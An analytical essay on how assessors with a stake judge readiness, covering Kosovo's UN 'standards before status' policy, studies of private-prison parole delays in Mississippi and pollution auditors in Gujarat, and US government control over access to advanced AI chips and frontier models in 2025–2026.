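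Some of the standards also gave Serbia a way to make Kosovo fail. Pristina could not hold a dialogue with Belgrade if Belgrade refused, and it could not make Serbs take part in its institutions. In October 2004 almost all Kosovo Serbs boycotted the elections after Serbia's prime minister urged them to. An assessor who counted the boycott against Kosovo would have let Serbia, which claimed the territory, influence the assessment.

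By February 2003, some politicians in Belgrade and Pristina wanted to settle Kosovo's status before it met the UN's targets, though each side expected a different result, according to a UN Security Council record. UN News' *Reaching UN targets essential for determining Kosovo's future* (2003) reported that the Council restated its full support that month for requiring the targets to be met first.

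### The riots of March 2004

On 17 March 2004, after reports that Serbs had caused three Albanian boys to drown, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people, some of them Albanians, died in two days of rioting. About 4,000 people, mostly Serbs, fled, and rioters burned hundreds of houses and dozens of Orthodox churches and monasteries. Holkeri's detailed plan for meeting the standards came out two weeks later.

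The riots were strong evidence that the Serbs' fears were reasonable. They also reflected badly on UNMIK and the NATO-led force, which were responsible for public order. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to review the work of everyone involved in Kosovo, including the UN. Annan (2004) sent Eide's findings to the Security Council in *Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General*.

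Eide came from outside UNMIK, though he reported to the man at the top of it, and he bluntly criticised both sides. The Albanian leaders had done "too little, too late" to stop the violence. The international organisations had misread the majority's mood, underestimated the danger to minorities and appeared "in disarray". He also found that plans to train a local police unit in riot control had existed for nearly three years, but the international side had apparently delayed the training because of disagreements about priorities. The administration assessing the local police was therefore partly responsible for their difficulty in containing the crowds.

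Eide wrote that the standards policy "lacks credibility". Both Albanians and Serbs thought the goals unachievable in the short term and doubted that the foreigners meant what they said. He added that the policy was partly "a tool to manage the interim period" until the outside powers were ready to discuss status. This admission against the UN's interest appeared in a report that the secretary-general had commissioned and then released, so it should carry a lot of weight. If he was right, Kosovo would have embarrassed the Council by meeting the standards quickly.

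Eide also noticed that the process was circular, because Kosovo's undecided status was one of the obstacles to meeting the standards on which a decision about status depended. Unemployment was 60 to 70 per cent, and he thought that settling the status would improve Kosovo's economic prospects. He argued that people could not take ownership of institutions if they "do not know what they own".

He recommended replacing the precondition with a short list of urgent and visible tasks: rebuilding houses and bringing Serbs back to them, improving security, and giving Serbs more control of local government where they were concentrated. The rest of the standards would continue to apply after Kosovo's status was settled. He wrote that UNMIK should hand over more powers and also be more willing to annul decisions and remove officials.

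Ritsher would have recognised the sequence, since the UN changed course after a riot when years of petitions had not persuaded it to. Eide insisted that a new strategy would not reward violence, and he has some support, because the foreign governments had decided months before the riots to hold a comprehensive review in mid-2005. Still, his report dropped the precondition less than five months after the riots had given the worst evidence yet about the safety of minorities, and it is hard to believe that the violence did not affect the timing.

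### Standards or the cost of waiting

In October 2005 Eide delivered the comprehensive review. He found that Kosovo had built new institutions and passed many laws, but that progress was uneven. The courts were weak, corruption and organised crime were serious, and very few Serbs had returned. He still advised starting talks on status. The UN Security Council (2005) agreed on 24 October that, despite the challenges still facing Kosovo, "the time has come to move" to the next stage.

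Opponents of independence found this absurd. Oberg and Mitic (2005), in *Kosovo*, pointed out that only two and a half years earlier the same governments had ruled out talks until Kosovo met basic standards of human rights. Knoll (2009), in *The Kosovo Status Process and the Prospect of Sovereignty*, recounts that Serbia's foreign minister, Vuk Drašković, asked why anyone would build the roof before the foundations. He also compared the Albanians to someone who wanted a university diploma before starting to study.

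They were right that Kosovo had not met the original condition, but Eide had explained in 2004 why he would not wait for it. He thought there would be no good moment to open the question, and that later moments would be worse. He expected delay to deepen the majority's frustration and make the minorities more vulnerable, while the economy worsened and the number of foreign troops and police fell.

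The threshold model can include this argument. Suppose that waiting does w units of harm to the ward whether or not it is ready, on top of the 2 units of harm from wrongful delay. Continued control then costs 2p + w, and release looks better when

p > (3 − w)/5.

At w = 1 the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the same as for an assessor who finds control a burden worth 1 unit. We therefore can't tell from the advice to start talks whether the Council was persuaded by the burden on Kosovars or the burden on the international administration. Eide mentioned both, worrying about unemployed Kosovars and about an international presence that was losing its strength. Concern for the unemployed is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, while concern about the weakening presence is closer to Britain's reasons for leaving Iraq.

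The evidence of readiness had improved in one respect, because Kosovo stayed calm when its prime minister, Ramush Haradinaj, resigned in March 2005 and surrendered to the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague, which later acquitted him. But one peaceful resignation cannot explain why the Council gave up a condition it had repeated for three years. The timing of the talks seems to have depended on the risks of further delay.

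The standards also had little to do with the likely settlement. In January 2006 the Contact Group (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia) said that a settlement had to be "acceptable to the people of Kosovo". As Knoll describes, its members also agreed on a private message for Serbia that, after the abolition of Kosovo's autonomy and what followed, a return to Belgrade's rule was "not a viable option". Russia's representative refused to deliver the message but did not stop the others from doing so. These arguments rested on consent and Serbia's past conduct, so they would have applied equally if Kosovo had failed all eight standards.

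### Independence under supervision

Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, led the talks for the UN. Serbia and Kosovo's Albanian leaders could not agree, and in March 2007 he proposed independence under international supervision. Kosovo would govern itself, with extensive protections for minorities and new Serb-majority municipalities. A resident international representative could annul laws and dismiss officials who violated the settlement. The European Union would send police and judges, and NATO would stay. Supervision would end once a steering group of states decided that Kosovo had carried out the terms.

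Under "standards before status", Kosovars had to show that they deserved a discussion of their status, and if nobody acted, UNMIK stayed in charge. Ahtisaari's plan reversed this usual order by letting Kosovars' decisions stand unless the supervisor found a reason to intervene. It also gave Kosovo's minorities an official in the country with the power to enforce the guarantees, which Iraq's minorities had lacked.

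Supervision makes it reasonable to release a ward earlier, even if the ward has become no more capable, because a mistake would do less harm. If a supervisor could prevent half of the 3 units of harm from premature release, a disinterested assessor would release when 1.5(1 − p) < 2p, or when p is above about 0.43. This assumes that the supervisor will notice abuses and act on them, which was only partly true in Kosovo.

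Russia would not accept Ahtisaari's plan, so the Security Council never adopted it. Kosovo's assembly declared independence anyway on 17 February 2008 and promised to honour the plan's terms. An International Civilian Office then supervised the new state without UN authority. Its head, the Dutch diplomat Pieter Feith, was also the EU's special representative, though five EU members refused to recognise Kosovo. In *« L'indépendance conditionnelle » du Kosovo*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, Feith asks whether he was supposed to speak for an EU that took no position on independence or for an office committed to it.

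Feith's office had the least influence where the danger of conflict was greatest. Serbs in the north of Kosovo continued to run their own institutions with Belgrade's support. The office aimed to create a Serb-controlled municipality in northern Mitrovica, linked to the government in Pristina, but Feith described this goal as still "largely aspirational". In the south, several new municipalities with Serb majorities began work, and there was no violence on the scale of March 2004 while supervision lasted.

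The steering group ended supervision on 10 September 2012. Its members had all recognised Kosovo, so they had an interest in declaring supervision a success, and Kosovo's government had been pressing them to finish. A strict assessor might have refused because of the north. But according to ECFR, the government agreed to further measures for the Serb community in the last weeks of bargaining. Conditions can evidently be useful when the reward is close and the supervisor can still withhold it. The League was in the same position with Iraq in 1932 but asked for much less.

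### Conditions and trusteeship

The best evidence for conditionality is what Kosovo's leaders did when they expected something in return. By July 2002 they had formed a government of ten ministries that included Serbs. After the riots, Albanian leaders toured the province to argue for the return of people who had fled, and in July 2004 they signed a joint declaration on reconstruction with Serb leaders. Eide thought that such steps owed more to foreign pressure than to a change of heart, but the pressure still got houses rebuilt. UNMIK also left behind a well-trained police service with officers from several communities, and the constitution of 2008 copied many of Ahtisaari's protections for minorities almost word for word.

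Many of these gains came from foreign money, training and troops, which Kosovo could have had without a test. Supporters of gradual, conditional independence also did not necessarily approve of how the UN had gone about it. The article *Earned Sovereignty* blames the UN's hesitation to transfer authority and begin the status process for leaving Kosovo "with an undefined and stagnant status". Another article, *Pitting Democratic Standards against Sovereign Rights*, written when Kosovo still had about 30,000 NATO-led troops, warned that using standards to postpone the question of status might turn people against the foreigners. The main victims of the March 2004 violence were Serbs rather than foreigners, but the frustration Eide described was much as the article had predicted.

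UNMIK might not have met its own standards either. It required local institutions to uphold the rule of law, yet Knoll (2008), in *Rights Without Remedies*, found that the legal framework set no limits on the powers of UNMIK or the NATO-led force. Voters could not remove the head of UNMIK, and the courts could not easily restrain him.

The legal scholar Ralph Wilde argues in *International Territorial Administration* (2010) that missions like this continue colonial trusteeship, with international organisations taking over the "civilizing" role after decolonisation and making it respectable again. On this view, removing the colonial power's selfish interest does not remove the main assumption that outsiders may govern people until those people have improved. In one way Kosovo had less protection than a trust territory, where the Trusteeship Council could at least question a separate administering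 power.

The comparison with empire fits the readiness test better than it fits the UN's arrival. UNMIK replaced a government that had just expelled much of the population, and most Albanians welcomed the mission. It took no land and imposed no permanent rule. If its original mandate had set a date for status talks, a similar mission would have been much harder to compare with an empire. By the time Cintron and colleagues wrote, a Kosovar civil servant was listing UNMIK after the Yugoslav Communists and the Serbian occupation as an authority that imposed "another form of waiting".

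## Private prisons and pollution auditors: the effect of a stake measured

In the historical cases the assessor's verdict usually suited its interests, but nobody can observe what it would have decided without those interests. Wood and Forbes might have advised against Philippine independence even if neither had governed the islands. British officials may sincerely have believed that Tanganyika needed more than twenty-five years. To separate bias from honest error, we would need a disinterested assessor's verdict on the same people at the same time. Harrison and Forbes gave opposite verdicts on the Philippines within a year, but each was judging his own work. The 1954 mission to Tanganyika had less at stake than Britain but also knew the country less well, so either difference could explain its more hopeful forecast.

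Adding more historical cases would not solve this. Rhodesia's settlers had much to lose from majority rule, but the country was also bitterly divided, which might have worried a disinterested assessor too. When a large stake and a real difficulty occur together, the history cannot show which caused the delay.

Researchers can measure the effect of a stake if there are many similar wards and something other than readiness determines which of them get an assessor with a stake. Studies of prisons in Mississippi and factories in Gujarat, India, come close to meeting these conditions. The prison companies gained from delay, as most colonial rulers did, while the factories' auditors gained from giving a pass, as Britain did in Iraq.

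### Paid by the day

Mississippi began using private prisons in 1996 and paid the companies a daily rate for each occupied bed, so a company received more the longer a prisoner stayed. The law required these prisons to cost at least 10 per cent less than the state's own. The companies could not decide when a prisoner was released; a parole board of five state employees did, by unanimous vote. But the board considered the prisoner's conduct, and it relied on the prison's own record of misconduct to assess it.

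Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, studied 26,593 prison sentences of one to six years that men began between May 1996 and July 2004. About 19 per cent of the sentences included time in a private prison. The state sent different men to the two kinds of prison, so a simple comparison would mislead. Men sent to private prisons had an average sentence of 3.7 years, compared with 2.75 for the rest, and were more likely to have committed robbery or assault.

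Mukherjee therefore used sudden changes in the number of private beds. The state preferred private beds, which were cheaper, and filled each new private prison within two weeks of its opening. Two men with the same sentence for the same crime could end up in different prisons because beds opened while only one of them was inside. For each man, she counted the net number of private beds that opened during his sentence, leaving out the first and last 90 days, when the state did not transfer prisoners. She used this count to predict who would go to a private prison, then used those predictions to estimate how much longer men served because they were in one.

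Her main estimate is 90 extra days, in a sample where the average man served just under two years. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from her standard error, is about 38 to 141 days. Measured as a share of the sentence, the effect is 4.8 percentage points, or about 64 days for the average man who went to a private prison. When she matched 1,009 private prisoners with similar men in public prisons, the difference was 71 days. These estimates range from about two to three months, and an earlier version of the study, *Does Prison Privatization Distort Justice?*, gave 60 to 90 days.

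This method works only if the new beds affected time served solely by changing where men were held. It also depends heavily on the adjustment for sentence length, because men with longer sentences were in prison for more openings of new beds. With no adjustments, it gives an implausible 953 extra days. After Mukherjee adjusts for sentence length, security level, county and changes over time, the estimate is 85 days, and it stays between 82 and 117 as she adds more details about the men. That stability is reassuring, and she has published her data and code, so others can test different adjustments.

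### The misconduct record

The most likely cause of the delay was the misconduct record. In private prisons, 46 per cent of men had at least one recorded violation, against 18 per cent in public prisons. Differences between the men explain part of this gap, but Mukherjee still found a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points after adjusting for those she could observe. This evidence is weaker than her evidence on time served, because the misconduct data begin in 2000, after most of the new beds had opened, so she could not use the openings to account for differences she did not observe.

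The cause of the extra violations is also unclear. Guards may have reported trivial offences to keep beds full, or they may have caught more of what went on. The private prisons may also have caused more misconduct. They paid guards about $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 in public prisons, and the complaints against them included too few guards and poor heating. If harsh conditions made men behave worse, the record was accurate, but the company had helped to cause the unreadiness it reported, as a colonial ruler could cause unreadiness for self-rule by training no officials.

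Men in private prisons served longer even though the parole board had no share in the companies' profits and its employer, the state, paid for every extra day. The board followed the same process for everyone, whichever kind of prison a man had been in, so it could not discount a record from a company that gained by his staying. The League's commission had much the same problem with Humphrys. Moving the decision to a disinterested judge may achieve little if an interested party still supplies the evidence.

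Mukherjee's model of the company's choice helps to explain how large such a distortion might be. Suppose the state pays P a day, the company spends C a day on a prisoner, and holding him d days too long costs the company Md² in effort. Its profit from the extra days is

(P − C)d − Md²,

which is greatest when d = (P − C)/(2M). Doubling the daily profit doubles the delay, and doubling M halves it. In the threshold model a small stake changes only the borderline verdicts, but here any daily profit at all produces some delay for everyone. Closer monitoring would raise M, and Mukherjee suggests that states appoint committees to check whether prisons have recorded violations correctly.

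Changing the payment should help too, but Mississippi's one attempt was too weak to show it. From May 2001 the state guaranteed two private prisons payment for 90 per cent of their beds. The prisons were usually more than 90 per cent full, so each additional prisoner still brought in money.

### Was the extra time wrongful?

Within three years of release, about a quarter of the men from each kind of prison had committed a new felony. Mukherjee estimates that private prison raised this share by 1.7 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1. That interval is too wide to tell whether the extra months made men less dangerous, or whether private prisons made them worse and cancelled the benefit.

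The study therefore provides good evidence that private prisons delayed release, but it doesn't show when anyone should have been released. A defender of the companies could say that the public prisons let men out too soon. Even so, similar men served different amounts of time partly because of which beds were free, and it is hard to see how that could be fair. The extra days also used up about half of the money the state expected to save.

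Public prisons also had a stake, since, as Mukherjee points out, their budgets and their employees' jobs depend on having prisoners. Her 90-day figure is the difference between private and public prisons, so if public prisons also held men too long, the full effect of having a stake would be larger. The study also cannot separate the effect of the daily fee from the effects of everything else that came with private management, such as lower wages.

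Mukherjee cites two related studies with similar findings, but one rests on a weaker comparison and the other concerns a different decision. In a working paper, Lindqvist (2008) found that young people in Sweden spent more days in privately owned treatment centres than in public ones, but did not address the possibility that the private centres received different young people. Dippel and Poyker (2019) found that private prisons appear to lengthen the sentences that courts impose. That may be because cheaper beds make prison more attractive to the state, an explanation that does not require any bias in the companies' reports.

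### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, which the plants chose and paid. On paper, an auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors presumably wrote down readings they had never taken.

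Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

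Towards the end they had the same colleges recheck a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This gave them a separate measurement of what the assessor was supposed to report, which Mukherjee and the historians lack.

The legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The rechecks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Honest errors would have scattered on both sides of the true figure. The auditors also seem to have reported some very clean plants as close to the limit, probably because it was cheaper to invent a passing reading than to take a sample.

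Under the new system, auditors put 39 per cent of plants in the band, against 14 per cent in the rechecks, so some false reporting continued. The table combines all air and water pollutants. It rests on the researchers' estimates and on the assumption that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit.

| Out of 100 readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the rechecks | 56 | 62 |
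| Within the limit, according to the auditors | 85 | 67 |
| False passes | 29 | 5 |
| Chance that a reported pass is true | 66% | 92% |
| Share of real violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, a pass raised the chance that a reading was truly within the limit from 56 to only 66 per cent. Under the new one, a pass raised it from 62 to 92 per cent.

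Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at plants in the new one. A comparison that also accounts for the plants' true pollution gives a result in the same direction, but it is too imprecise to be sure of. Firms that slanted reports for paying clients were more truthful when the payment and checks changed, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors. People who blame the character of a particular governor or commissioner may likewise miss much of the problem.

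### What the plants did about it

Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution once reports were accurate. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70 per cent of the board's responses to readings above ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

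A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reason to think those readings were real, but the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled payment and rechecking as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. The fee also nearly doubled, so auditors could afford to take the samples. The parts probably support one another, because an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the sampling if nobody checked the work, and a plant that still chose its auditor would look for a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for their effect, but other changes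 that year might have contributed. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a proposal for auditing AI systems, credits the greater accuracy to pooled payment, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the others.

The old system was also an unusually bad starting point, since the board, the auditors and the plants all considered it unreliable. A similar reform would probably achieve less where auditors already measure most of what they report. Each year about 30 per cent of the plants filed no audit, though adjusting for this did not change the main findings. Two years may have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who rechecked their work.

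### The remedy after the experiment

The board approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and they began only in 2015. The four researchers belong to the research network J-PAL, whose *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors at random so that neither auditors nor officials can choose. Plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL says that the board "integrated the tested reforms".

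3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had still not introduced on-site rechecking by 2019, even though 3ie had helped to fund the experiment and so had an interest in a success story. Officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official said that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were feasible. 3ie thought that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the omission. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not measure how well Gujarat's permanent system works, because the state left out the rechecks that catch false reports. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes, but in 2019 both still let plants certify their own compliance.

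India's national government issued its Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur explain that the rules provide for random selection of auditors. But if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails if the official gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. Adeel and Thakur object that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another and does nothing about bias when the government owns the plant. They also criticise the rules for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. According to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025), the government left the fees and the method of payment to later guidelines, so the rules alone do not show whether auditors will depend on the plants for money.

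*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, promoted mandatory outside audits to curb illegal mining. He was confident that they would ensure compliance, but his confidence in his own policy is weak evidence that they would.

### From prisoners and factories to peoples

These studies give more reason to suspect bias when an assessor has a stake, but they do not show how much to discount a colonial governor's verdict. The 90 days in Mississippi are an average, so Mukherjee could not identify any particular man whose release the company had delayed. An average from prisons is even weaker evidence of whether Wood and Forbes were wrong.

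The size of the bias could easily differ between private prisons and colonial governments. A court sets an end date for a prisoner's sentence, which limits how long a company can hold him, while India and the Philippines had no such limit for decades. But a governor had to answer to a distant parliament and sometimes to newspapers, and may have cared about the people he governed. A prison company's daily fee is also much easier to identify than a government's mixed interests.

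Pollution is easier to assess than readiness because the limit is a fixed number and a second person can measure the same chimney ten days later. A verdict on readiness is a forecast, so credit ratings are a closer comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that a stake affects forecasts as well as measurements, although the agencies may have differed in other ways.

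Random assignment also needs an authority that both sides must obey. The High Court and the board could impose an auditor on a factory and close the factory if it refused, but nobody had that power over Britain or the United States. The United Nations could have drawn the members of its visiting missions by lot from states without colonies and paid them from its own budget. That would have kept the administering powers off the missions, but a common pool removes a financial stake without removing political ones. Jaipal's government opposed colonial rule without being paid to, and Washington overruled Sears through his job as a diplomat.

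Rechecking is easier to transfer, because many claims about readiness include facts that someone can check. Wood and Forbes announced their visits in advance, but they could have visited some randomly chosen towns without warning. The League could have asked to see a random sample of Iraqi court files instead of relying on Humphrys's word. This would have given it a much better idea of how the courts treated ordinary people in 1931, but Orts could not have learned from any sample of files how the government would treat minorities after Britain left.

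## The United States and access to the most capable AI, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 the United States government decided which countries could buy the most advanced AI chips, and then who could be first to use the most capable AI models. It had this power because American companies designed most of the chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI, and built the leading models. Officials gave access to buyers they trusted to use the technology safely and keep it away from American rivals, above all China. Access therefore depended on being judged ready, though the foreign states and private organisations being judged wanted a product rather than self-rule.

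### Quotas for most of the world

President Joe Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before he left office. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners of the United States, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty other states under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Some 120 countries in between each received a quota through 2027 equal to about 50,000 of the leading chips of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had installed twice that number in one data centre in 2024.

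The quotas were less strict than they sound. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards them, and a company that met American security standards could apply to buy far more. A government could also double its country's quota by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's.

This condition was much clearer than the "stable government" that Congress had asked of the Philippines, because buyers could read the numbers and security standards in advance. The tiers were harder to justify. Seventeen of the European Union's twenty-seven members, including Poland, a NATO ally, were in the middle tier. Poland could raise its quota by agreement, but Washington had discretion over whether to promote it to the top tier.

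The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and it promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed possibilities including a stricter worldwide licensing system without tiers and new controls on smuggling hotspots.

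Meanwhile, officials bargained with individual buyers. The United Arab Emirates, a middle-tier country, promised that month to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it wanted at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let one Emirati and one Saudi company each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The department attached security conditions relevant to the risk that the chips might reach China. The investment promise was worth a great deal to the United States but had no bearing on that risk.

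In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which stopped the sales. By August the government was willing to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 per cent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". That is a coherent strategy, but a different argument from saying the chips were harmless. A government that takes a share of the revenue stands to gain by finding a sale safe, so its approval is weaker evidence of safety than if it took nothing.

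### Chips that never cross the border

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, without importing chips. The United States restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

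The new rule interferes more in other countries' affairs than a refusal to sell does. For example, the owner of a data centre in Malaysia may now need the US government's permission to keep a large Chinese customer, even though neither is American.

### From the companies' lists to the government's

The companies that built the models were the first to decide who could use them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It kept the model from the public but let selected partners use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. An organisation that neither company picked had no one to appeal to. A company could favour good customers when choosing partners, just as it could serve its own interests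 when setting its safety thresholds.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government such a model up to thirty days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing.

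Ten days later the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June reported that the directive barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using them, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the government's records, and its *Complaint* (2026) says officials had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model.

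On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of trusted partners. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that the group included more than 100 companies and institutions. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. OpenAI also released its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

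The government then took over the lists, according to two people who spoke to CNBC in July. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that they said partners in Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit official approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

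The government's own paperwork tends to support the two sources' account. In October the government had to list the records it was withholding from Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which includes 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a model. The government said it had derived the names from customer lists that the companies submitted. So it seems that the companies proposed partners and officials approved them. That gives the companies a larger role than CNBC's sources implied, but it is still a form of approval.

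### A seven-page secret

The government finished its framework for reviewing models around 1 August but did not publish it. Officials presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but the thresholds and the list of partners remained unknown to the public and much of the industry (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean" the government would broadcast them.

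Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended those briefings. They told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Several officials, rather than a single office, review each model. Nobody could say whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner.

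On 30 October the government refused to release any of the thirty records it had found, including the seven-page framework. One of its grounds was an exemption for classified information. An official had called the framework unclassified in August, so either somebody had classified it since or the official had misspoken. When asked for the programme's legal authority, the government cited a draft executive order, which it also withheld.

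There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers could try to "game" official benchmarks. A published hacking test might also help hackers. But an examiner can keep the questions secret and still publish the rules for entering, passing and appealing. Protect Democracy asked for rules of that kind and expressly did not ask for the classified tests.

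More than 25 organisations from the left and the right, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for the same in September. According to The Next Web, they complain that secrecy helps the biggest developers, who have seen the framework, while smaller and open-source developers have not.

### Britain's testers wait their turn

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading American developers had let it test models before release. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and had the right to go first "because they're American companies".

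Anthropic had already kept its new Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The official's reason is plausible, since a few weeks' head start helps defenders. But the request also excluded, for those weeks, the assessor best placed to check American findings. Britain did something similar in 1931 when it opposed a League inquiry in Iraq. The institute has its own interests, as a branch of an allied government that wants early access, but they differ from Washington's. At Geneva, conflicting interests had led to sharper questions.

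The Telegraph reported that the administration reversed the request in October. Reuters could not get a comment from the administration or either company, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain regained a practical opportunity to test models early but did not gain a published right to do so.

The American testers' independence has since come into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, nominally an independent division, to report informally to a White House office. If the report is right, the centre's staff now answer partly to the people who decide what to do with the models they test.

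| Measure | Who sets the threshold | Published? | Who can appeal | What the assessor gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Commerce Department | Yes, in numbers | A company refused a licence, within the department | A lead over China and a say in other countries' security rules |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Commerce Department | Yes | As above | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Glasswing and Daybreak, before July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | At each company's discretion | Nobody | Customers and goodwill |
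| Trusted partners, from June 2026 | The NSA's director for models, other officials for partners | No | Nobody, under the order | First use of new models and leverage over developers |
| Request about Britain, September 2026 | White House cyber office | No, it came out in the press | Nobody, though Britain could lobby | The first look at each model |

The appeals listed in the table are weak. A company refused a chip licence appeals to a senior official in the same department, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. Trump's June order includes the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court. A foreign hospital that wants a model, or a foreign government that dislikes its quota, has nowhere to appeal.

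A better precedent in American law is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a system of film censorship partly because "the censor's business is to censor", which made a censor less likely than a court to respect free expression. The Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled, and foreigners abroad could not rely on the case. But the same procedure would suit a decision that officials must make quickly and partly on secret evidence.

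### The evidence of danger

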